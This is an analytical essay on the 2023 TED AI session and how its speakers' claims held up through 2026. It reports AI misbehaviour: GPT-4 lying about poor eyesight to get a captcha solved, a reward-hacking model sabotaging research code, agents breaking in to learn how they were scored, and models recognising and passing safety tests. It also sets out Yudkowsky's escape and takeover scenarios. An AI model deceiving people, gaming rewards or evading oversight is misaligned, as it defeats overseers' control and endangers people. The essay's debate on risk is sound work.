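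Marcus told Anderson that guardrails reacted to particular words rather than to meaning. For example, a question about the religion of the first Jewish president had produced an evasive reply. He added that bad actors could use a model without guardrails, such as one Meta had released.

Models still invent facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues trace much of the problem to how developers score models. On a test that counts only correct answers, a model scores better on average by guessing than by admitting ignorance, so training for high scores encourages guessing. They want tests to penalise confident errors more heavily than admitted uncertainty. This change would not give a model knowledge it lacks, but their explanation suggests that Marcus was too quick to treat invention as built into neural networks.

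Marcus was right that propagandists would use AI. In *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024), OpenAI described accounts that used ChatGPT to write articles for websites posing as American news outlets, along with short comments for social media. Most of the social media posts attracted few or no likes, shares or comments. OpenAI has since reported disrupting other such campaigns and has generally found little real engagement with them. Marcus had feared the volume of misinformation most, but in these cases volume did not bring an audience. He had also complained in Vancouver that nobody could measure how much misinformation there was or how much of it came from language models. These cases do not provide those measurements, because OpenAI can see only what happens on its own service.

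Marcus's technical remedy was to join two traditions in AI. Symbolic systems, such as route planners, apply explicit rules and facts. They reason dependably, but people have to build much of them by hand. Neural networks learn from examples and apply to almost anything, but handle truth badly. Marcus compared the two to the fast intuition and slow deliberation described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and took the human brain as proof that both can work together. He admitted that he did not know how to combine them in a machine.

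The best example for his argument came later, from mathematics. In AlphaGeometry, a 2024 system from Google DeepMind, a language model suggested extra points and lines for a diagram and a symbolic program deduced what followed from them. Together they solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems. Nobody has a program of that kind for checking whether a professor harassed a student. A chatbot can look for sources, but Bing did so and still repeated the false accusation.

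### A global agency

Marcus did not trust companies to fix these problems alone. He proposed a global, neutral and non-profit body, which he later called the International Agency for AI in an essay for Communications of the ACM. Governments, large technology companies and universities would back it, and it would look for technical solutions as well as rules. He suggested releasing AI in phases, as drug companies do in clinical trials, and requiring a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) before deployment. To show that the public was ready, he cited a survey from the previous day in which 91 per cent agreed that AI should be carefully managed.

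No such agency exists as of late 2026. In April 2024, Marcus was pleased with progress at the United Nations and the Council of Europe. The Council opened a treaty on AI for signature that September, and in August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue between governments. Neither the treaty nor the panel gives anyone the power to hold back a model. An agency with that power would need American support, but the Trump administration told the United Nations in September 2025 that it rejected global governance of AI. Safety cases have fared better, though the companies set the terms themselves. OpenAI now wants safety cases for its largest training runs.

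Marcus shared some of Yudkowsky's concern about control. One of his examples was a test in which GPT-4 got a person to solve a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, by claiming to have poor eyesight. But in a later podcast with Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Marcus called extinction an extreme outcome that he did not think "particularly likely". He worried about the mayhem that machines might cause if nobody knew how to make them do what people want.

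### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky began by saying that nobody understands how modern AI systems work. Engineers adjust a vast collection of numbers until the system performs better, rather than writing the rules it follows. Researchers have since learned to trace small parts of the process. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model picked out possible rhymes before it wrote the line that would end in one. By their own estimate, the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and nobody can yet determine a model's goals by examining its numbers.

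He then predicted that companies would at some point build something smarter than humanity, though he did not know when. His "wild guess" was that it would take at most two more advances as important as the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. The rest of his argument does not depend on the date.

When people train an AI by rewarding answers they like, they select for behaviour that looks good to them, and many different aims could produce that behaviour. Yudkowsky expected the differences between those aims to show once an AI was smarter than its trainers. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, describes a small-scale example. After a model had read about ways to cheat on coding exercises and learned to use them, it also began to misbehave on unrelated tests, and in one of these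 it tried to sabotage research code 12 per cent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the wider misbehaviour. The experiment supports Yudkowsky's point that approval can teach the wrong lesson, but it also shows researchers finding a fault and repairing it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded that humanity would face something smarter than itself that wanted nothing people value, and that humanity would lose. He said he could not predict how, and compared the conflict to a game against Stockfish, a leading chess program. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will win, but to predict each of its moves, a person would have to play as well as it does.

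The chess comparison explains why people should not feel safe just because they can't picture the attack. It is weaker support for the claim that the smarter side must win. Chess players start with equal forces, and even Stockfish will lose if it starts with too few pieces. An AI would start without its own factories or laboratories, against people who control the electricity supply. To complete the argument, Yudkowsky has to assume that a large enough advantage in intelligence overcomes any such handicap, or that people will have given the AI control of these resources by then.

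### Only one try

Yudkowsky's argument depends mostly on the claim that people get a single attempt. He told the audience that they did not need to accept his exact forecasts, only to expect the first really critical try to go badly, because an AI smart enough to be dangerous would differ in important ways from its weaker predecessors. He thought people could solve alignment with the unlimited time and retries that science normally assumes it has, but that a failure in this case would leave nobody to try again.

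The best objection is that the critical attempt may be much like earlier ones. If AI improves gradually, developers will see many failures in systems almost as capable as the dangerous one, and can repair their methods each time. Their safeguards may also not have to be perfect. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) describes a debate in January 2026 where Yudkowsky's position had not changed, while the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg argued that approximate safety through layers of defence might be enough.

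How much the layers help depends on whether they fail independently, and a clever opponent would look for a flaw they share. If a laboratory has four safeguards that each fail one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all four fail together with probability 0.1⁴, or once in 10,000. A 2 per cent chance of a shared flaw that defeats all four raises the total to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0001, which is slightly over 2 per cent and about 200 times as high.

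Gradual progress also doesn't remove the sudden change that comes when an AI becomes able to take over. Before then, it has a reason to behave well whatever it wants, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do when it could succeed. Researchers can stage false opportunities, but an AI that recognises the test can pass it. The objection still seriously weakens Yudkowsky's certainty, because researchers can learn something about stronger systems from weaker ones, and the more they can learn, the less reason there is to think that everyone will die.

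### Escape, motive and violence

Anderson said that an AI would presumably have to escape its controls and start commanding real-world resources, and asked Yudkowsky to "paint one or two possibilities". Yudkowsky answered that if someone sent an air conditioner's design back to the 11th century, people could build it but would still be surprised by the cold air, because they wouldn't know the law of nature behind it. He then suggested extreme persuasiveness, a virus that gave people a cold and made them easier to persuade, and artificial organisms built from materials stronger than proteins. Apart from persuasion, these are mostly things an AI might do after escaping, so he only partly answered Anderson's question.

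Anderson next asked why an AI without envy or anger would want to go in that direction. Yudkowsky said that almost any goal without a limit would lead there. If an AI wanted, among other things, an endless supply of tiny molecular squiggles, it would use more and more material. It might kill people as a side effect, or to stop them from building a rival. This argument does not apply to an AI whose goals are all limited, and the only reason Yudkowsky gave on stage to think such goals unlikely was that training might produce strange ones.

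He said he had no realistic plan. The best he could offer was an international ban on large training runs, with governments tracking all sales of specialised chips and monitoring every data centre. Signatories would have to be willing to risk a shooting conflict to destroy an unmonitored data centre in a country that had not signed. He did not expect this to happen, and he thought the six months proposed in the pause letter were far too short.

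Anderson told Yudkowsky that some people in AI feared he could become "a very destructive figure" and asked whether he would draw a line anywhere. Yudkowsky replied that the task needed states and international agreements. He said that he had never proposed that individuals use violence, and that the decisive argument against it was that it would not work.

He also said that force ultimately lies behind all international agreements, which is too sweeping. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, relied on trade restrictions and on money for poorer countries. A ban on training runs could start in a similar way, because very few companies can make the most advanced chips. The question of using force would arise if a country with its own chip supply refused to join. Bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centre could kill millions. That risk might be defensible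 for someone as sure of extinction as Yudkowsky, but it is very hard to justify for anyone who thinks the odds are unknown.

### The evidence of 2026

Reviewing the talks a year later, Marcus wrote that AI was no closer to having the means or the motive to wipe out humanity. The means, at least, have grown since then. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

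Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, partly from the company's experience with earlier models, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in its current ones. Yudkowsky's main argument is that this inference will fail when it matters most. Anthropic lists among the limits of its analysis that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

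Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked that analysis for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The reviewers expect different terms for future reviews.

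METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more non-public data and agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low. But METR considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If each generation of models speeds up work on the next, developers have less time to learn from each generation's failures. A low rating for July's models is also weak evidence about a superintelligence, since Yudkowsky never claimed that models this limited would kill everyone.

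The Hugging Face break-in is a plainer answer to Anderson's question about escape than a designer virus. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) records that by 30 September METR's president had testified about it at a Senate hearing called "Rogue AI". The agents' apparent motive, to learn how they were being scored, fits Yudkowsky's claim that an AI needs no malice to overstep its limits. People discovered the attack, investigated it and changed how OpenAI trains its models. The case is good evidence that current training does not reliably keep capable agents within bounds. It is much weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because these agents were weak enough for people to catch.

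## How the audience responded, and what the format left out

### Two shows of hands

On the day of the AI session, the TED audience answered by show of hands whether AI excited them and whether it scared them. Axios reported that most people said yes to each question, so some must have said yes to both.

The mood was different at a private dinner about AI the next day. Leberecht (2023), in *We Are All Going to Die, Thanks to AI*, recalls that the host asked the 150 or so guests to raise a hand if they were "only concerned", and one did. About half then raised a hand for "only excited". Leberecht, who was sitting beside the one "only concerned" guest, told him that he now felt the same way.

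The word "only" makes the two counts hard to compare. Someone both excited and scared would have raised a hand twice in the theatre and not at all at the dinner, so the guests who never voted may have shared the theatre's mixed feelings. It is still striking that half the dinner guests said they had no concerns a day after Yudkowsky's talk, though a dinner on AI may have drawn an unusual number of people who build it or invest in it.

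Neither count shows whether the talks changed anyone's mind, because nobody asked the same people the same question before and after. The Munk Debates in Toronto did this at a debate that June, where Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued that AI research poses an existential threat and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. About two thirds of the audience agreed with the motion beforehand, and slightly fewer did afterwards. Two hours of debate between well-known scientists barely moved the vote, so it would be surprising if Yudkowsky's six-minute talk had greatly changed opinion in Vancouver.

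### Reactions to Yudkowsky

MediaPost describes an anxious audience that laughed nervously at Brockman's remark about Viagra spam. People also laughed during Yudkowsky's appearance, sometimes because he meant them to. He thanked them for coming to his "brief TED talk", a play on an old internet joke, and pulled a stupid face while agreeing that an AI would be smarter than he was. Other laughs may have come from discomfort, or from people who took a blunt sentence for a joke.

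Leberecht saw "astonished faces" in the theatre, but many people stood to applaud at the end, whereas Cool Hunting saw only "a handful" stand for Brockman. People may have stood for the speaker's courage without accepting the argument, and the dinner suggests that many did not accept it.

The TEDx channel released Eliezer Yudkowsky's talk early by mistake. On 7 May, bayesed (2023) shared the video in *TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a post on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded. Some viewers thought less of the talk because they took it for one given at a local TEDx event. TED released it officially on 11 July, twelve weeks after he gave it, under the title *Will superintelligent AI end the world?* (Yudkowsky, 2023). By then his fear looked less eccentric, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement on 30 May calling the risk of extinction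 from AI a global priority.

Readers on LessWrong argued about whether Yudkowsky was the right person to give the talk. One, who had entered the field because of him, wrote that he made people want to find reasons to disagree, and that he should either improve quickly or step aside. Another replied that the audience had stood because he seemed genuine, like a scientist warning of a disaster, and that people might have suspected a smoother speaker of wanting something from them. The critic conceded that this talk, unlike earlier appearances, had not sounded condescending. Others complained that molecular squiggles and exotic biology sounded like science fiction, and said that an attack on power stations would have been easier to believe.

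Most of these people already knew the argument and were guessing how strangers would take it. Anderson's questions are better evidence. After the talk, he still wanted to know how an AI would escape and why it would want to harm anyone. Newcomers need both steps of the argument, and Yudkowsky had left them out. He might have covered them with more time, but not just by polishing the talk.

### Was the programme balanced?

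VC Cafe thought TED "did a good job balancing" AI's promise with its dangers, and Marcus praised the range of speakers a year later. But VC Cafe found no real answers to the risks, only a sense that the industry should agree on an ethical code and help regulators set limits. That understates what the speakers offered, since Marcus had proposed a global agency and Yudkowsky a ban. However, neither proposal had much chance of adoption, and the builders did not discuss either on stage.

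Leberecht was less happy with the builders, none of whom struck him as particularly trustworthy. Their concern seemed casual, perhaps because they had so much money at stake. Both he and MediaPost compared Brockman's approach to Facebook's old motto, "move fast and break things". The comparison is a little harsh, because OpenAI had spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it. But in both cases a company tries something on the public and learns from what goes wrong, while other people suffer much of the harm.

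Axios noted that the talks said less about jobs, and about the danger that AI would favour the rich and powerful and harm already marginalised people. Choi covered part of this when she warned about a few companies controlling the largest models. Jobs were a more obvious omission. Leberecht cites an estimate that AI would eliminate 300 million of them, but this overstates a Goldman Sachs report from that March. The bank estimated how much work AI could automate, and many workers whose tasks were automated would keep their jobs. Leberecht also points to illustrators in China's video game industry who were already losing work to image generators.

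None of the six speakers was among the researchers best known for studying the harm AI already does, such as Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Joy Buolamwini and Margaret Mitchell. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong about darker-skinned women up to 34.7 per cent of the time and about lighter-skinned men less than 1 per cent. On 31 March 2023, Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major published a reply to the pause letter, saying that talk of powerful future minds distracted from what companies were doing now, including exploiting workers and taking other people's data.

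This position was public two weeks before TED called Yudkowsky. It differs from Choi's and Marcus's because more reliable AI would meet many of their objections but would not help the people who label its training data. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI's contractor. Wang's company depended on large numbers of contract workers to prepare data, so he was an obvious person to ask about their pay.

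Some of these researchers may have declined an invitation from TED, though nothing on record suggests it. TED later hosted speakers with similar views. At the TEDWomen conference in October 2023, the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni gave a talk called "AI is dangerous, but not for the reasons you think", about energy use, copyright and bias. Rumman Chowdhury, who tests AI systems for bias and other faults, spoke at the main conference in 2024.

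### What direct argument brought out

The speakers in Vancouver answered Anderson but not each other. Brockman never had to reply to Yudkowsky's claim that humanity would get only one try, because he had already finished. Anderson put some of the critics' objections to Brockman in advance, but he could not follow them up as the critics would have. Nobody asked Brockman what sort of failure would make OpenAI stop, or asked Yudkowsky what evidence from weaker systems would make him less afraid.

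TED AI in October did little to fix this. Anderson called it possibly "the most TED content in a single day", according to *At TED AI 2023, experts debate whether we've created "the new electricity"* (2023). The speakers did not agree on whether human-level AI would be good or dangerous.

That summer, the writer Coleman Hughes brought together Yudkowsky, Marcus and Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, for a podcast that shows what a similar discussion might have added to the session. Aaronson published the transcript in *Will AI Destroy Us?* and remarked that the alliances kept changing, with each of the three at some point arguing against the other two.

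When Hughes asked Yudkowsky what it would mean to back off from AI, he returned to the international ban he had proposed in Vancouver, this time specifying that nobody could train anything more powerful than GPT-4. That limit might be lowered as algorithms improved. If North Korea stole a shipment of chips and built a data centre, the signatories would have to be ready to destroy it with conventional weapons. Without that commitment, he said, countries might refuse to join for fear of giving someone else the lead.

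Aaronson answered that, in his experience of research, scientists make progress on enormous problems by finding smaller ones they can solve, and he thought AI safety could advance the same way. He conceded that this takes time and that there might not be enough. He could imagine a danger so imminent that he would support intervention, but he was "not ready to go there", because threatening airstrikes could cause the sort of catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

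Marcus put himself somewhere in between. He agreed that nobody should bomb data centres, but he wanted governments to start drafting treaties at once. He had been surprised that Microsoft kept its chatbot Sydney running after it behaved strangely. He feared that in a real emergency, companies would pursue their own interests and governments would have nothing in place to stop them.

The podcast showed that Marcus's agency and Yudkowsky's ban differ about timing and proof, though in Vancouver they could have passed for weaker and stronger forms of the same idea. Yudkowsky wants enforcement before anyone can demonstrate the danger, since he thinks a demonstration would kill everyone. Aaronson would need to see an imminent threat first, and Marcus wants institutions ready in case one appears. None of them said what would count as a sufficient warning, and Hughes moved on to the meaning of general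 intelligence, though a follow-up question would have been more useful than another opening statement.

Aaronson guessed that Hughes had looked for podcast guests who disagreed widely but all accepted that AI could be catastrophic, and who did not regard talk of catastrophe as a distraction from more immediate harms. That would rule out Gebru and her colleagues. Better debate would therefore have solved only part of the problem with the TED session, because the choice of guests would still have determined which disagreements the audience heard.

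### Marcus's verdict after a year

In April 2024, as that year's conference opened, Marcus reviewed how well the talks had held up. He judged the "realists", Choi and himself, to be the "best calibrated". Choi had said that language models were unreliable, and they still were. Bad actors were also using them, as Marcus had said. He thought the optimists had done worse, since OpenAI's image generator still had trouble with the English alphabet and Khan's tutor had made basic maths mistakes in a Wall Street Journal review. He also noted that Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would kill everyone had not come true so far.

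Marcus was grading his own talk, but his bias matters less than his decision to judge the talks after one year. That favoured him and Choi, because they had mostly described faults that existing systems already had, and these only had to persist. Khan was describing what schools might become, which would take longer. Yudkowsky warned of extinction but gave no date. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent a year would still have thought humanity 95 per cent likely to survive until April 2024, so its survival was almost no evidence against him.

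The faults Marcus chose are also out of date. Image generators now spell well, and language models that once made mistakes in school arithmetic now prove research-level theorems. His verdict was reasonable for April 2024, but a reviewer writing today would have to be kinder to Brockman, at least about how capable the technology would become.

### TED's later programmes

That same month TED announced "a renewed emphasis on debate", a new slogan and an additional conference. The emphasis on debate suggests that TED's leaders also saw limits in a series of uninterrupted talks. But Anderson returned to a one-to-one interview for the most prominent AI guest of 2025.

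Anderson interviewed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at TED in April 2025. He had asked one of the company's models for the most penetrating question he could put to Altman, and he read it out. It asked who had given Altman the moral authority to reshape the future of the species. *Chris Anderson interviews Sam Altman at TED 2025*, a viewer's account, describes Altman as guarded and at times annoyed. When asked about his core values, Altman talked about OpenAI's goals. He called people's fear of AI "totally rational" but compared the technology to a discovery in fundamental physics and said "this is going to happen".

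Brockman had relied on much the same idea in 2023, that progress would continue whatever one company did. A critic on stage might have objected that a technique's existence does not determine how fast companies use it. Altman and Brockman later made a similar assumption, that laboratories can agree to hold back, when they proposed shared limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

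The rest of that conference was mixed. WBUR's *Speakers at TED 2025 celebrated AI's potential and warned of its dangers* (2025) mentions technology moguls, anthropologists and poets speaking about AI. Quillette's *Does TED Still Make Sense?* (2025) called the belief that big ideas can save humanity "painfully dated". In UKTN's podcast *The 'crushing' collapse of tech ideals*, from the same month, Anderson himself discussed why AI developments were terrifying and how badly the technology industry had let down its early ideals. But as he prepared to hand over TED, he still thought AI could bring out the best in humanity, according to eNCA's *Exiting TED leader clings to tech optimism*.

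Anderson's successor as the public face of TED is Sal Khan, who closed the 2023 session. Good Good Good's *TED announces new leadership* confirms that Khan joined the board in late 2025 as "vision steward", after a nine-month search. Logan McClure Davda, not Khan, became chief executive, and Khan kept his job at Khan Academy, according to Slashdot's *Sal Khan Will Become the Public Face of the TED Conference*. Anderson moved towards fundraising and philanthropy, according to Jones in *We're way past peak TED Talk*. TED illustrated its announcement with a photograph of Khan and Anderson speaking together at the AI session, so the two evidently had at least a short exchange there, though the press coverage had not mentioned it.

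The appointment gives someone who sells AI products to schools a say in how TED presents AI. In April 2026, TED, Khan Academy and the testing company ETS also announced a joint venture in higher education, described in Khan Academy's *Introducing the Khan TED Institute, a New Approach to Higher Education* (2026). These ties could create a conflict of interest.

However, the 2026 programme does not look like an advertisement. Khan curated its second day with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, the social technologist Divya Siddarth and the journalist Angus Hervey. TED's *Bold ideas, big stakes* (2026) lists a talk by Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, who warned that 50 million American workers could lose their jobs to AI and that the country had no coordinated response. The philosopher Carissa Véliz spoke about algorithms that judge people before they have acted. Jonathan Haidt,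 who writes about children and social media, wanted companies to prove that AI is safe before children use it, a demand that applies directly to Khan's tutor. These talks filled much of the gap Axios had found in 2023.

A day later the programmer Peter Steinberger described an AI agent that had improvised a way to translate speech, though he had not programmed it to. The neuroscientist Anil Seth then argued against believing that such systems are conscious. TED's *Health, wealth and AI* (2026) pairs the two talks but mentions no discussion between the speakers. In TED's accounts of these two days, nobody argues, as Yudkowsky did, that AI might kill everyone.

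Anderson was still hosting alongside Khan when the conference ended its eleven years in Vancouver (TED, *Au revoir*, 2026). The next conference is in San Diego in March 2027. Its theme is "Our terrifying, exhilarating future", which TED (2026) calls "pretty stark".
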